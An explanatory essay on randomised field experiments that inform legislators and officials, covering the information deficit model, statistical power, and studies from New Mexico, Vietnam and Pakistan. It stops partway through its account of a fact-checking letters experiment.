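# Field experiments on informing legislators and officials and changes in their decisions

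## The information deficit model applied to officials, and how experiments test it

Officials, meaning elected politicians, their staff and civil servants, decide on more subjects than they can study. Universities, government research offices, think tanks and interest groups send them polls, briefings and summaries of research, mostly in the hope that better-informed officials will decide better. Observation alone rarely settles whether this works, so over the past two decades a small number of researchers have run experiments. They pick some officials at random, give them information that the others do not get, and compare what the two groups later do. In an early example, Butler and Nickerson (*Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, 2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in the summer of 2008 and gave a random half of the state's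 legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

Much of the effort to brief officials is based on the information deficit model, which assumes that people decide badly mainly because they lack facts, so giving them the facts will change what they do.

### Where the model comes from

Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the deficit model's name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a scholar of science and society, wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. Wynne was attacking what he took to be the conventional view of the public and science. In an article that same year, he and Robin Millar summed up that view as the belief that "if only the public was properly informed", people would think better of scientists and support more funding for them.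 They attributed a similar view to the Bodmer report, the Royal Society's 1985 report on public understanding of science.

Nerlich had trouble finding the deficit model in the Bodmer report. The report made the milder claim that wider understanding of science would improve public decisions because people decide better when they understand the issue, "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". One reader pointed Nerlich to a passage that comes closer, on how support for basic research is higher among people who know more science. Few people seem to have endorsed the deficit model by name. Critics inferred it from how scientists and institutions behaved, so a fair test needs a version that someone who briefs officials for a living would accept.

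The information deficit model has done poorly as an account of the public. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?*, gave its axiom as "the more you know, the more you love it", but reported that surveys show only a small positive correlation between knowledge of science and approval of it, and a weaker one or none on controversial subjects. Ziman (1991), in *Public Understanding of Science*, described British surveys in which people who understood more science were keener on powerful new computers but more opposed to research on human embryos. Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, studied how Cumbrian sheep farmers responded to scientific advice after the Chernobyl fallout. He took it as already accepted that the public's uptake of science depends mainly on trust in the institutions behind it, and added that this trust depends on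 people's social relationships and identities. *In science communication, why does the idea of the public deficit always return?* (2016) argues, however, that the deficit model has a necessary but not sufficient role.

### Five premises about officials

People who study how governments use research know the same idea under other names. De Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010), in *Knowledge in process?*, call it the "knowledge push" explanation, in which the supply of research leads directly to its use and good research automatically finds more users. They object that policy changes in small steps, that quality alone does not win policymakers' attention, and that often nobody is clearly responsible for passing findings on to them. Yet *Open science at the science–policy interface*, a review of writing on scientific advice, finds this linear view implicit in most of the studies it covers.

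Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, divide the path from research to its use into six stages, each building on the one before: transmission, cognition, reference, effort, influence and application. They surveyed Canadian social scientists and found that the main barrier was at the first stage, in whether researchers sent their results to practitioners at all. Their data came from the researchers themselves, who may not be the best judges of whether anyone read their reports or acted on them.

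Seen from the official's desk, the model needs five premises:

1. Officials lack the information.
2. They take it in when someone offers it.
3. They believe it.
4. Because they believe it, they decide differently.
5. The decision becomes policy.

In an invented example, a county council of seven must decide whether to replace the traffic lights at a dangerous junction with a roundabout. A university sends each councillor a policy brief, a short summary of the evidence that roundabouts sharply reduce fatal crashes. One councillor is leaning towards no. If the county engineer told her the same thing last spring, the brief adds nothing and the first premise fails. If she has two hundred other emails and never opens the brief, the second fails. She may read it but discount it because the university's transport centre takes money from a firm that builds roundabouts. She may believe it and still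 vote no because the shopkeepers beside the junction dread a year of roadworks and she needs their support. Or she may switch to yes, but the council still rejects the roundabout by four votes to three. The traffic lights stay in all five cases, so someone who looked only at the junction could not tell which step had failed.

An argument that depends on a long chain of premises can easily fail even when no single premise is especially weak. If each of five premises has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five hold about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 90% each, the figure is still only 59%.

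In practice, the chain of premises seems to break at different points. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) finds that legislators appear to hold accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they vote on it. It credits the legislature's procedures, since the legislators had no special expertise beforehand and were no better than the public at learning. If that is right, a briefing just before a vote adds little, though the same briefing months earlier might have added much more. In *Political Responsiveness, Information Provision, and Capacity Gaps*, Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet (2025) gave senior politicians in Pakistan a telephone system for putting questions to citizens. The politicians were keen to ask and citizens answered at fairly high rates, but the politicians failed to use the answers, so the chain held through the second premise and broke somewhere after it.

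The deficit model's premises describe only one way information can affect policy. A briefing might also change a vote by reminding a legislator that the bill exists, or by suggesting that somebody is watching how she votes. A changed vote is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it looks, unless the researcher also knows what the legislator believed before and after the briefing.

### Why researchers randomise

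Comparing legislators who attend briefings with those who do not is an unreliable way to test whether briefings work, because legislators choose whether to attend. A senator who goes to a lunchtime talk on solar subsidies may already plan to sponsor the solar bill, and the comparison would wrongly credit the talk with her vote. An opponent might attend to hear the other side's best arguments, which would bias the comparison the other way. Even simple characteristics differ. When Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, invited Brazilian mayors to a session on research findings, younger and college-educated mayors were more likely to come. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for unrecorded motives. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) notes that information in legislatures generally "is not randomly allocated", which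 is why earlier studies had to rely on indirect tests.

If a lottery decides which legislators are offered a briefing, the groups with and without the offer will have roughly equal numbers of committed supporters, committed opponents and legislators who never read briefings. If the groups later vote differently by more than chance would explain, the offer caused the difference.

A field experiment randomly assigns people in their real work to different conditions and measures what they then do. A survey experiment randomly varies what respondents read in a questionnaire and measures their answers. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) showed 1,713 local policymakers across the United States tables describing pairs of hypothetical programme evaluations. It randomly varied 15 features of the evidence, including whether it came from a focus group or a randomised experiment. This design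 is good at isolating which features of a study officials care about, and it can reach far more officials than any one legislature has. But it puts the evidence directly in front of them, so it doesn't test the second premise, and their answers don't commit them to anything.

### Invited, and actually there

Researchers cannot make officials attend a briefing, so field experiments usually randomise the invitation. Uptake is the share of those invited who attend, or who open or read what they receive. When uptake is below 100%, researchers have two effects to estimate.

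Suppose a research office has a list of 200 officials. It invites a random 100 of them to a briefing on a bill, and 40 attend. Later, 58 of the invited officials support the bill, compared with 50 of the uninvited. The intent-to-treat effect is the difference in support between everyone who was invited and everyone who was not, whether or not they attended. Here it is 58% minus 50%, or 8 percentage points.

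Sixty of the invited officials never heard the briefing. If the invitation by itself moved nobody, and no uninvited official slipped in, then the 40 who came must account for all eight extra supporters. That gives the effect on the treated, the estimated effect on officials who took the information in because someone offered it:

effect on the treated = intent-to-treat effect ÷ uptake = 8 ÷ 0.40 = 20 points

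Comparing the 40 attenders directly with the 60 absentees would mix the briefing's effect with differences in who chose to come. Suppose 32 of the attenders (80%) and 26 of the absentees (43%) support the bill, a gap of 37 points. The uninvited group should also contain about 40 officials who would have come if asked and 60 who would not. If 26 of those 60 support the bill, the other 24 of the group's 50 supporters are would-be attenders, which means 60% of the would-be attenders support it without a briefing. The briefing therefore raised support among officials like them from 60% to 80%, and the remaining 17 points of the gap reflect who chose to come. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run experiments on government and politics, also warns that people who depart from their assignment are unlikely to be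 a random subset.

An organisation deciding whether to send invitations should use the intent-to-treat effect, because it accounts for invited officials who don't attend. Someone who wants to know whether information influences officials who hear it should use the effect on the treated, though this estimate describes only the kind of official who attends.

### What counts as a changed decision

Experiments on officials measure very different things. From the furthest from a decision to the closest, the usual outcomes are these:

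| Outcome | What the researcher observes | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | An official opens an email or a report | Whether she read it, let alone believed it |
| Stated beliefs | Her answer to a question about the facts or the policy | Whether she would act on it, and whether she gave the answer she thought the researcher wanted |
| Public statements | A speech, post or press release | Whether a vote will follow |
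| Cosponsorship | A legislator's public signature in support of a bill before a vote | Whether the bill will ever reach a vote, and what she would do if it did |
| Roll-call votes | The recorded vote of each legislator | Whether the bill becomes law |
| Policies adopted | A law, programme or practice in force | How well anyone carries it out |

This ranking orders outcomes by how close they are to a decision, but the closest outcome is not always the most useful. Clicks are plentiful and respond to small nudges. Roll-call votes are scarcer, and party leaders have often settled them in advance, so a briefing can change a legislator's mind without changing her vote. Cosponsorship is a useful middle option because it is on the public record, yet a legislator can usually sign or decline without a party line to follow. The ranking also fits legislators better than executives, since a mayor who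 can introduce a programme directly needs no roll call to turn a belief into policy.

An experiment's findings at one level do not carry over to the next. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which strong evidence shifted the attitudes of local officials across the United States, which supports the third premise. Testing the fourth and fifth premises requires a study that tracks officials after they return to work.

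### How much a small legislature can reveal

Legislatures are small, which limits the statistical power of experiments inside them. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

Take a chamber of 70, the size of New Mexico's House of Representatives. A researcher briefs 35 members at random and leaves 35 alone, and without any briefing half of them would vote yes. A yes-or-no vote at even odds has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

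√(0.25/35 + 0.25/35) ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percentage points. Gaps of that size between the groups are quite ordinary when the briefing does nothing, just from the luck of who landed where.

The smallest effect that the study can reliably detect is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 33 percentage points. The multiplier is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, from the 80% target for power. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, gives the formula, and the economist Jakiela teaches the same multiplier in *Power Calculations*. The briefing would have to raise support from 50% to 83%, changing about 12 of the 35 votes, for the researcher to count on detecting its effect.

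Few briefings can be that persuasive. If this one added 10 points, a large effect for a short memo, the study would have about a 13% chance of detecting it, according to the formula in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 784 legislators, more than the 435 in the US House of Representatives.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In this chamber, an estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds about 23 points. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant positive estimate is more than twice the true effect. EGAP warns of this problem in general terms, and it is a reason to be wary when an experiment in one small legislature reports a large effect.

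Partial uptake raises the smallest effect an experiment can detect. J-PAL's formula divides the detectable effect by the difference in uptake between the groups, so if only 40% of the briefed members read the memo, the smallest detectable effect on those readers is about 84 percentage points. In a chamber where half the members would vote yes anyway, support can rise by at most 50 points. If 90% would vote yes anyway, the noise falls and the smallest detectable effect with full uptake shrinks to about 20 points, but support can rise by only 10.

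One way around this is to adjust for characteristics that predict votes well, as party and past votes usually do. In one of EGAP's simulations, where background variables explained about two-thirds of the variation in the outcome, a study of 500 people that adjusted for them had as much power as a study of 1,500 that did not. Another way is to follow each legislator over several bills, although ten votes by one person carry less information than one vote each by ten people. Suppose a study records ten votes from each of the 70 members, and half of the variation in votes comes from stable differences between members. By J-PAL's adjustment for clustered data, the 700 votes carry as much information as about 127 independent ones, and the detectable effect falls from 33 points to about 25, which is still very large for a briefing.

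All this affects how to read a null result, a finding of no detectable effect. If the two groups of 35 voted identically, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly minus 23 to plus 23 percentage points, so the data would be consistent with a useless briefing or with one that persuaded a fifth of the members who received it. Favero et al. (2025) note that researchers can learn little from a null result when the estimate is very imprecise. Another EGAP guide, *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, adds that such results rarely mean that the intervention did not work. The five premises suggest some other explanations. The members may have already known the facts, or never opened the memo. Researchers can begin to distinguish between these by recording who opened it and asking members afterwards what they believe. By contrast, a null result from a thousand separate town governments,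 with a narrow interval around zero, would rule out all but small effects.

Spillover, in which officials who received information pass it to colleagues in the comparison group, can also hide a real effect. Legislators share committees and offices, and they talk. Suppose a briefing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a yes vote for anyone who learns its contents, and half of the comparison group learns them second-hand. Support in the comparison group rises by 10 points, so the researcher measures a difference of 10 points, half the real effect. Randomising whole committees, or whole towns whose officials seldom meet, reduces spillover. It also generally reduces statistical power, because there are fewer committees than legislators.

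Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalyzed the New Mexico experiment, allowing for the possibility that legislators passed information to one another. He estimated that the total effect of the polls was about twice what Butler and Nickerson had reported. Two years later he published a correction. A coding error had made all the legislators equally close in ideology, and once he fixed it, there was insufficient evidence that second-hand exposure had changed anyone's vote. Because the experiment included so few legislators, the amount of spillover remains unknown and may not have been small.

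## Telling legislators what their constituents think

Politicians who want to be reelected have good reason to learn what their constituents think, but many misjudge it. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 politicians in American state politics about opinion in their own districts on nine issues. In 2012 and 2014, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, with Republicans accounting for most of the error. Republicans and Democrats gave different estimates even for the same district, so at least one party had to be wrong. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, found a similar bias among congressional aides. The premise that officials lack information therefore seems sound for constituent opinion.

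One likely cause is who gets in touch. Broockman and Skovron note that Republican citizens had become especially likely to contact legislators, above all Republican ones. Liaqat (2020), in *No Representation without Information*, a study of local politicians in Pakistan, sets out a simple model of why more contact need not help. Suppose half of a district's voters are property owners, 70% of whom favour a policy, and the other half are tenants, 30% of whom favour it. True support is 50%. If the owners contact their representative four times as often as the tenants do, her impression of support is

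0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Doubling the number of conversations leaves this figure at 62%. She just becomes surer of it, unless she realises that her visitors are unrepresentative.

Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, found evidence of unequal contact and projection, the habit of assuming that others share one's views. Pereira matched six waves of a survey of Swedish members of parliament with surveys of the public on 24 policy issues. Members were 12 percentage points less likely to identify the majority opinion correctly when white-collar voters disagreed with the median voter in a party. They also overestimated support for policies they favoured.

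Pereira then tried to reduce these errors. Days before two national referendums, he asked 2,917 local elected officials in Switzerland to estimate support in their own municipalities, then compared their estimates with the results. Officials encouraged to consider the electorate more broadly were 4 to 9 points more likely to predict the local majority. Those encouraged to avoid projection overestimated support for their favoured policies less, but were no better at predicting the majority. Some of the original error therefore came from how officials used what they already knew, which the information deficit model leaves out. A good poll should still help, since it replaces the politician's impression with a number from a representative sample.

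### A tax rebate in New Mexico

In a New Mexico experiment, Butler and Nickerson surveyed an average of about 150 people in each of the state's 70 House districts, enough to estimate support in a district to within about 8 points. Shortly before a vote on a tax rebate bill, they sent 35 of the 70 representatives a letter with the results from their own districts. They then looked at how the representatives voted.

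Across the chamber, representatives who received a letter were 16 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, though the confidence interval includes zero. This average is a poor summary because some letters reported high district support for the bill and others reported low support. The letter reduced the chance of a yes vote by about 37 points where support was low and made almost no difference where it was high. The conclusion that informed legislators voted with their districts therefore depends on the results from low-support districts.

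This pattern makes sense if representatives had assumed that people like getting money back. Bayes' rule describes how someone should combine an earlier estimate with new evidence: she averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose a representative expects 65% support, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and receives a poll that shows 45% with a standard error of 4 points. Her new estimate is

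(4² × 65 + 10² × 45) ÷ (4² + 10²) ≈ 48%

She now believes that a majority of her constituents do not support the bill, and she may change her vote. A poll showing 70% would have raised her estimate to about 69%, but she already meant to vote yes. If her own guess had been as precise as the poll, the bad news would have lowered her estimate only to 55%, still a majority. A poll is most likely to change a vote when the legislator was unsure of her own guess and the result is surprising enough to reverse her view of what the majority wants.

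Butler and Nickerson set out reasons to expect the effect to vary between districts, which makes the split more credible than one found by chance. But the groups are tiny. If half of the districts counted as low-support, the 37-point effect is a difference between two groups of 17 or 18 representatives, or six or seven votes. If votes are evenly divided, an estimate from groups of that size has to exceed about 33 points to be statistically significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than 37 points.

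Coppock reanalyzed the experiment to test whether the letters had also influenced representatives who never received one. He assumed that information passes more easily between ideologically similar legislators, and tried many combinations of a direct effect and an indirect effect. For each combination, he removed the assumed effects from the recorded votes and checked whether what remained was unrelated to the random assignment, as it should be if the combination was right. This method doubled the estimated effect, but that result did not hold after Coppock's later correction. The original experiment still provides suggestive evidence from one vote in one chamber.

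### A dashboard that few legislators opened

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, tried something similar on a much larger group and got a very different result. They invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their districts, built from a large 2016 national survey. Despite extensive efforts to get legislators' attention, only 11% opened it in the first of two studies and 2.3% in the second, about 300 legislators in total.

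To test whether the dashboard made its users more accurate, Kalla and Porter later asked legislators to estimate opinion in their districts. Only 43 answered. Legislators who had seen polling from their own districts were off by 18 points on average, compared with 16 points for those who had seen a placebo and 18 for those who had seen nothing. Kalla and Porter concluded that elected officials may resist factual information.

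The two studies' evidence of low uptake is solid, since it comes from thousands of invitations and points the same way in both. The evidence that users failed to learn is very weak, and some may have learned quite a lot. It rests on 22 legislators who had seen their districts' polling. If errors vary between legislators with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing those 22 with a group of the same size could reliably detect only an improvement of about 8 points or more, which is nearly half of the total error. Answering was also voluntary, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups who answered are alike.

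The low uptake matters more for anyone planning to send polls to politicians. If the dashboard had cut the error among legislators who opened it by a third, or 6 points, the average error among all invited legislators would have fallen by less than 1 point at 11% uptake.

### Infographics for Vietnam's National Assembly

Constituents' opinions seem to have had more influence in Vietnam, which is surprising because candidates for its National Assembly must pass official vetting and opposition parties are illegal. Voters do get some choice, with about two candidates for each seat. In *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in Single-Party Regimes*, Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019) worked with the Assembly's library before delegates debated an education law in the summer of 2018. They randomly assigned 470 delegates to receive an infographic about the views of citizens in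 their province, one about the views of local firms, or neither.

Contact details were public for only 69 of the delegates, so the researchers hired an assistant who spent several weeks finding the rest. Assembly officials said delegates would be reluctant to open letters from unofficial sources, so an institute at a state university agreed to send the infographics under its own letterhead, three weeks before the session.

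In a survey by the library, 71% of the delegates who had received citizens' views said they were prepared to debate the law, compared with 48% of those who had received nothing. They were also more likely to speak about it (51% compared with 41%). Receiving firms' views had little effect on either measure. The *Journal of Politics* version (Todd, Malesky and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern and describes the evidence on what delegates said as mixed.

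The 23-point difference in preparedness is less impressive than it looks. It excludes more than a third of the delegates, mostly because they did not answer the survey. The survey also asked about two farming laws that the infographics did not mention, and delegates who had received an infographic were about 14 points more likely to call themselves prepared for those as well. Malesky and colleagues attribute this to delegates noticing that somebody was taking an interest in them. That leaves about 9 points specific to citizens' views on education. Being prepared also does not show which side a delegate will take, and the Assembly publishes only vote totals, so outsiders cannot check how each delegate voted.

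A year later the researchers ran a stronger test, on a labour law over which workers and firms openly disagreed. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) sent citizens' views to 152 delegates and firms' views to 160. Another 158 received only the Assembly's official research on the bill. This time the researchers also varied the cover letters, reminding some delegates that the 2021 elections would be competitive and others that a central decree required them to reflect their constituents' preferences.

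Delegates who received citizens' views were 10.5 percentage points more likely than the others to speak, but nearly all of that effect came from those whose letters mentioned the election. These delegates were 15.2 percentage points more likely to speak and 12.7 percentage points more likely to criticise amendments that would weaken workers' protections. Delegates who received the same kind of infographic with a reminder of the decree behaved almost the same as those who received nothing.

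This result does not fit the information deficit model well, because delegates with equivalent information acted differently depending on what they read about their careers in the letter. The election reminder was not enough by itself either, since delegates who received it with firms' views did not respond. The delegates seem to have needed both usable information and a reason to act on it.

That reason is less clear. The effect on speaking was much larger among delegates from uncompetitive seats than among those from competitive ones (22 points against 4), and larger among delegates nominated by central institutions than among local nominees (31 against 8). Delegates in safe seats have little reason to fear defeat, but Malesky and colleagues suggest that these delegates wanted to win by a landslide, which party leaders may treat as a qualification for higher office. The researchers' original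 plan did not include this explanation, so it needs a separate test.

The labour law experiment also tracked whether delegates' suggestions appeared in the final law, which is rare in experiments on legislators. Delegates who received citizens' views and the election reminder were 8.2 percentage points more likely to have a suggestion reflected in the law, from a base of about 12%. This is some evidence that a changed decision becomes policy. The evidence would be stronger if we could tell which suggestions changed the drafters' minds and which matched what they already planned to do.

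### Two experiments in Pakistan

Liaqat measured what politicians believed before informing them, which makes it easier to see why they responded. He surveyed 4,578 voters in Lahore about nine choices, such as whether solid waste or drainage was the bigger problem, and asked 653 local politicians to estimate the results. The politicians identified the majority's choice 59% of the time, while guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. Their estimates were off by an average of 25 points. They were more accurate about local services than national questions, but still did badly. Most wanted to know more, and two-thirds of the comparison group signed up for a future report on citizens' preferences.

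The politicians' party, the second-largest in the country, wrote to all of them asking for recommendations on the nine issues and promising to take the answers into account. A member of the research team then visited a random two-thirds of the politicians and explained the survey results on six of the issues. The politicians wrote down their recommendations in private and handed them over in a sealed envelope. Politicians without the survey results recommended the majority's choice 52.6% of the time, and receiving the results raised this by 7.6 percentage points.

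Liaqat tested whether the politicians were just being polite to the visitor who had explained the survey. He arranged for the party's district office to telephone some of them a few days later and ask similar questions without mentioning the survey. The effect was 5.8 points, close to the effect on the written forms in the same areas. His team also read some politicians a short message about the importance of citizens' preferences. The message made no difference, so the survey results probably did more than remind politicians that voters matter.

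The more detailed results suggest that politicians gave the survey evidence more weight when it surprised them and when they were less confident in their own judgment. Those who had underestimated support for a policy responded more to the true figure than those who had overestimated it. Survey results about women raised agreement with the majority by 10.9 points, compared with 5.8 points for results about men. The politicians' estimates were about equally inaccurate for both sexes, but 46% of the male politicians said that they knew men's preferences better, while only 16% said that they knew women's better.

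Incentives mattered in Lahore as they did in Vietnam. Directly elected politicians moved 9.4 points towards the majority's choice, while the effect on those who held appointed seats or had run on someone else's ticket was too small to distinguish from zero. In a pilot, Liaqat also told politicians how accurate their guesses had been. Those with poor scores were visibly upset, and some spent a long time defending their original views and refused to believe the data. He dropped the scores from the main experiment. People who brief politicians may do better to leave out such scores too, though the evidence from the pilot is anecdotal.

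The Lahore experiment ends with recommendations to party leaders, while the telephone study in another Pakistani province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, looked at what politicians did next. In *Press 1 for Roads*, Golden, Gulzar and Sonnet (2025) worked with 40 of the 47 provincial legislators who had volunteered, and let 20 of them, chosen at random, ask voters recorded questions by telephone. Over the eight months before an election, about 17% of the citizens on the call list answered at least one question, and the legislators received reports of the answers. The legislators made no more visits to the areas they had called than to similar areas they had not, and their vote share did not change. Most of the academics and policy experts the researchers consulted had expected the system to succeed.

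Golden and colleagues attribute the failure to a "capacity gap", in which politicians learned what people wanted but lacked the money and competent administrators to provide it. This is plausible in a poor province, and it would mean that the failure came at the last step, turning a decision into policy. The answers may also have been too general to act on. Sixteen of the 20 legislators used a question suggested by the researchers' staff, which asked voters whether to focus on education and health, development works or legislation. A legislator who learns that most people chose development works still doesn't know which road to repair. The politicians in Lahore, by contrast, received answers to specific questions that their party had just asked them to settle.

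### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate a cause, but some explanations fit the results better than others.

| Experiment | How the information arrived | Decision ahead | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Mexico | Letter | Roll call on a tax rebate | Fewer yes votes where support was low |
| American state legislatures | Invitation to an online dashboard | No particular vote | Few legislators looked |
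| Vietnam | Infographic by post | Debate on a specific law within weeks | More delegates spoke |
| Lahore | Visit from a researcher | Recommendations to the party, the same day | More agreement with the majority |
| Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | Report on voters' answers | No particular decision | No more visits to the areas called |

Differences in timing fit the results best. In New Mexico, Vietnam and Lahore, politicians received the information shortly before a decision to which it applied. The dashboard and the telephone system offered more general information, which politicians could use at any time but apparently mostly did not. The method of delivery might explain the dashboard's failure just as well, because legislators had to log in to see the information, whereas a letter would have reached them directly. But it does not explain the result in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, where legislators did receive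 their reports directly.

The source of the information probably affects whether politicians open it. The researchers in Vietnam followed the advice about official senders, and might well have found nothing otherwise. But university researchers ran both of the American experiments, so an academic source alone cannot explain why only one worked. Politicians may also forget the source once they have the information. Malesky and colleagues found a delegate who used their information in two speeches but could not remember where it came from.

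Polarisation is harder to rule out as an explanation. A legislator has little use for a poll of her district on guns or abortion if her party has a fixed position, but she has more room to follow one on a one-off rebate. Pereira also cites evidence that politicians regard opinions they disagree with as less informed. In Lahore, supporters of the two main parties differed by less than 10 points on every issue, and Vietnam had no rival party to oppose. The experiments in which information worked therefore all took place where party lines were probably weak. Khyber Pakhtunkhwa again doesn't fit the pattern, because party loyalties are weak there but the information had no visible effect.

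How much attention an issue gets explains little. The Vietnamese labour law drew 50,000 page views on the Assembly's website, about five times as many as any other bill, and the New Mexico rebate was also prominent. But Kalla and Porter also tried to correct misperceptions about prominent policies, and the choices in Lahore included street lights and drains. Prominence could even make a poll less effective if legislators hear so much about an issue that they feel sure of their constituents' views.

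That kind of confidence may be part of the problem in the United States. Liaqat suggests that American politicians could value such information less because they have other sources, including frequent opinion polls. Yet the surveys of their beliefs show that many are badly mistaken despite these sources. A legislator who feels well informed has little reason to open a dashboard, and if she does, Bayes' rule implies that she should change her beliefs only a little.

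Politicians seem most likely to use their constituents' opinions when they are about to make a specific choice and their party leaves them free to make it. Researchers could test the effect of timing by sending the same district polls to some legislators days before a vote and to others several months earlier. They could test the effect of party pressure by sending legislators polls on two bills in the same session, one that divides the parties and one that does not.

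## Information told apart from pressure

Information changes what an official believes about the world, while pressure changes what she expects to gain or lose from a decision. A poll can change a legislator's vote either by correcting her beliefs about her district or by making her worry about the next election. The information deficit model is about correcting beliefs.

Information and pressure overlap, since an official can fear a consequence only if she believes in it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a message would still matter to her if nobody could ever find out how she voted. Evidence that a vaccine works would still matter, but a promise to print her vote in the local newspaper would not. A poll of her district would still matter if she feels a duty to follow her constituents, but not if she follows them only to keep her seat.

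### One letter that does both

Suppose a campaign group writes to legislators before a vote on free school meals. The group tells each legislator that a poll found, say, 61% of voters in her district support the bill, and that it will tell those voters how she votes. If legislators who get the letter support the bill more often than those who get nothing, the reason might be the poll, the threat, or simply the reminder that the vote was coming.

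To find out, a researcher could send every legislator a letter about the bill from the same group, and randomly vary whether it includes the poll and whether it includes the threat. With invented results, support for the bill might look like this:

| | No threat | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No poll | 50% | 58% |
| Poll | 54% | 66% |

The poll alone adds 4 percentage points and the threat alone adds 8. Together they add 16, 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a threat to inform voters worries a legislator more when she has just learned that most of them disagree with her. Any reminder effect from the letter itself would raise support equally in all four groups, and its size could be measured by comparing them with a fifth group that received no letter.

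The Vietnamese labour law experiment came close to this design when it combined citizens' views with a reminder of the coming election, and most of its effect came from the combination. Few researchers can recruit enough legislators for such a design. With four equal groups, the standard error for the combination's extra effect is twice that for the overall effect of the poll or the threat, so detecting an extra effect of the same size takes four times as many legislators.

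### Emails and phone calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan, a researcher at Michigan State University, ran two experiments in which constituents asked state legislators to support a bill. In the first, published in 2009, the bill's supporters emailed a random group of New Hampshire legislators. *Writing your representatives*, an essay for people considering such campaigns, reports that legislators received about three emails each on average and that the emails raised votes for the bill by 20 percentage points, although one of its footnotes gives 12. Bergan concluded that the effect was substantial and that phone calls might work even better. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints this conclusion.

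Bergan and Rick Cole then tested phone calls during a 2011 campaign for a bill that would require Michigan's public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them directly to their legislator (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and the number of calls made no detectable difference.

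Neither the calls nor the emails contained much information about opinion in the district. In Michigan, the legislators who got calls were chosen at random, so their districts were on average no more supportive of the bill than the others. In New Hampshire, each legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails come from 0.1% of them. Under Bayes' rule, evidence should strengthen a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. A campaign could almost certainly find three willing writers among 3,000 people whether 40% or 60% of them supported the bill. If the chance is 99% at 40% support and 100% at 60% support, a legislator who initially thought the two levels equally likely should, after getting the emails, think there is about a 50.3% chance that support is at 60%.

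Some legislators may have read too much into the messages, as in Liaqat's model of unrepresentative visitors. They may also have learned that the bill existed or that at least a few people cared about it a lot, or they may have worried that the callers would remember how they voted. Bergan suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents about most issues. That fits the calls working as a reminder slightly better than as a threat, since 65 disappointed voters would pose a greater threat than 22.

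The calls did not have a detectably larger effect in competitive districts either, where legislators have the most to fear from annoying voters. But Michigan has only 148 legislators, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between types of district. *Writing your representatives* notes that the study was also too small to distinguish the effects of different numbers of calls.

Both experiments probably overstate the effect of contacting a legislator. Each covers one bill in one state, and small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect. Bergan also warns that the anti-bullying bill attracted little media coverage and that the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects smaller effects on polarised issues.

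Yan (2020) compared calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff with calls from constituents. According to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023), the staff's calls made legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls made them more likely to. If legislators had only lacked facts about the bill, the staff's calls should have worked at least as well, because the staff presumably knew more about it. But constituents have votes, and legislators may also find them more believable than a paid advocate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pressure from that of trust. Calls from voters in a neighbouring district would help to separate the two, since those callers would be just as believable about the bill but unable to vote against the legislator.

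Another approach keeps the sender the same and adds only the pressure. In *Getting a High Heel in the Door*, Wiener sent state legislators requests for a meeting with a women's lobby group. Some requests also signalled that the group was mobilising constituents. Women legislators were twice as likely as men to respond to the simple request, and the added signal affected men and women differently. An average effect of pressure can therefore hide large differences between officials.

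### Warnings about fact-checkers

In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested something much closer to pure pressure. In the months before the November 2012 election, they assigned 1,169 legislators in nine American states to three groups. One group received three rounds of letters reminding them that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had a branch in their state. The letters said that legislators could lose their seats over false statements, and enclosed two examples of PolitiFact's harshest rating, "pants on fire". A placebo group received letters that mentioned only a study of the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a control group received nothing.

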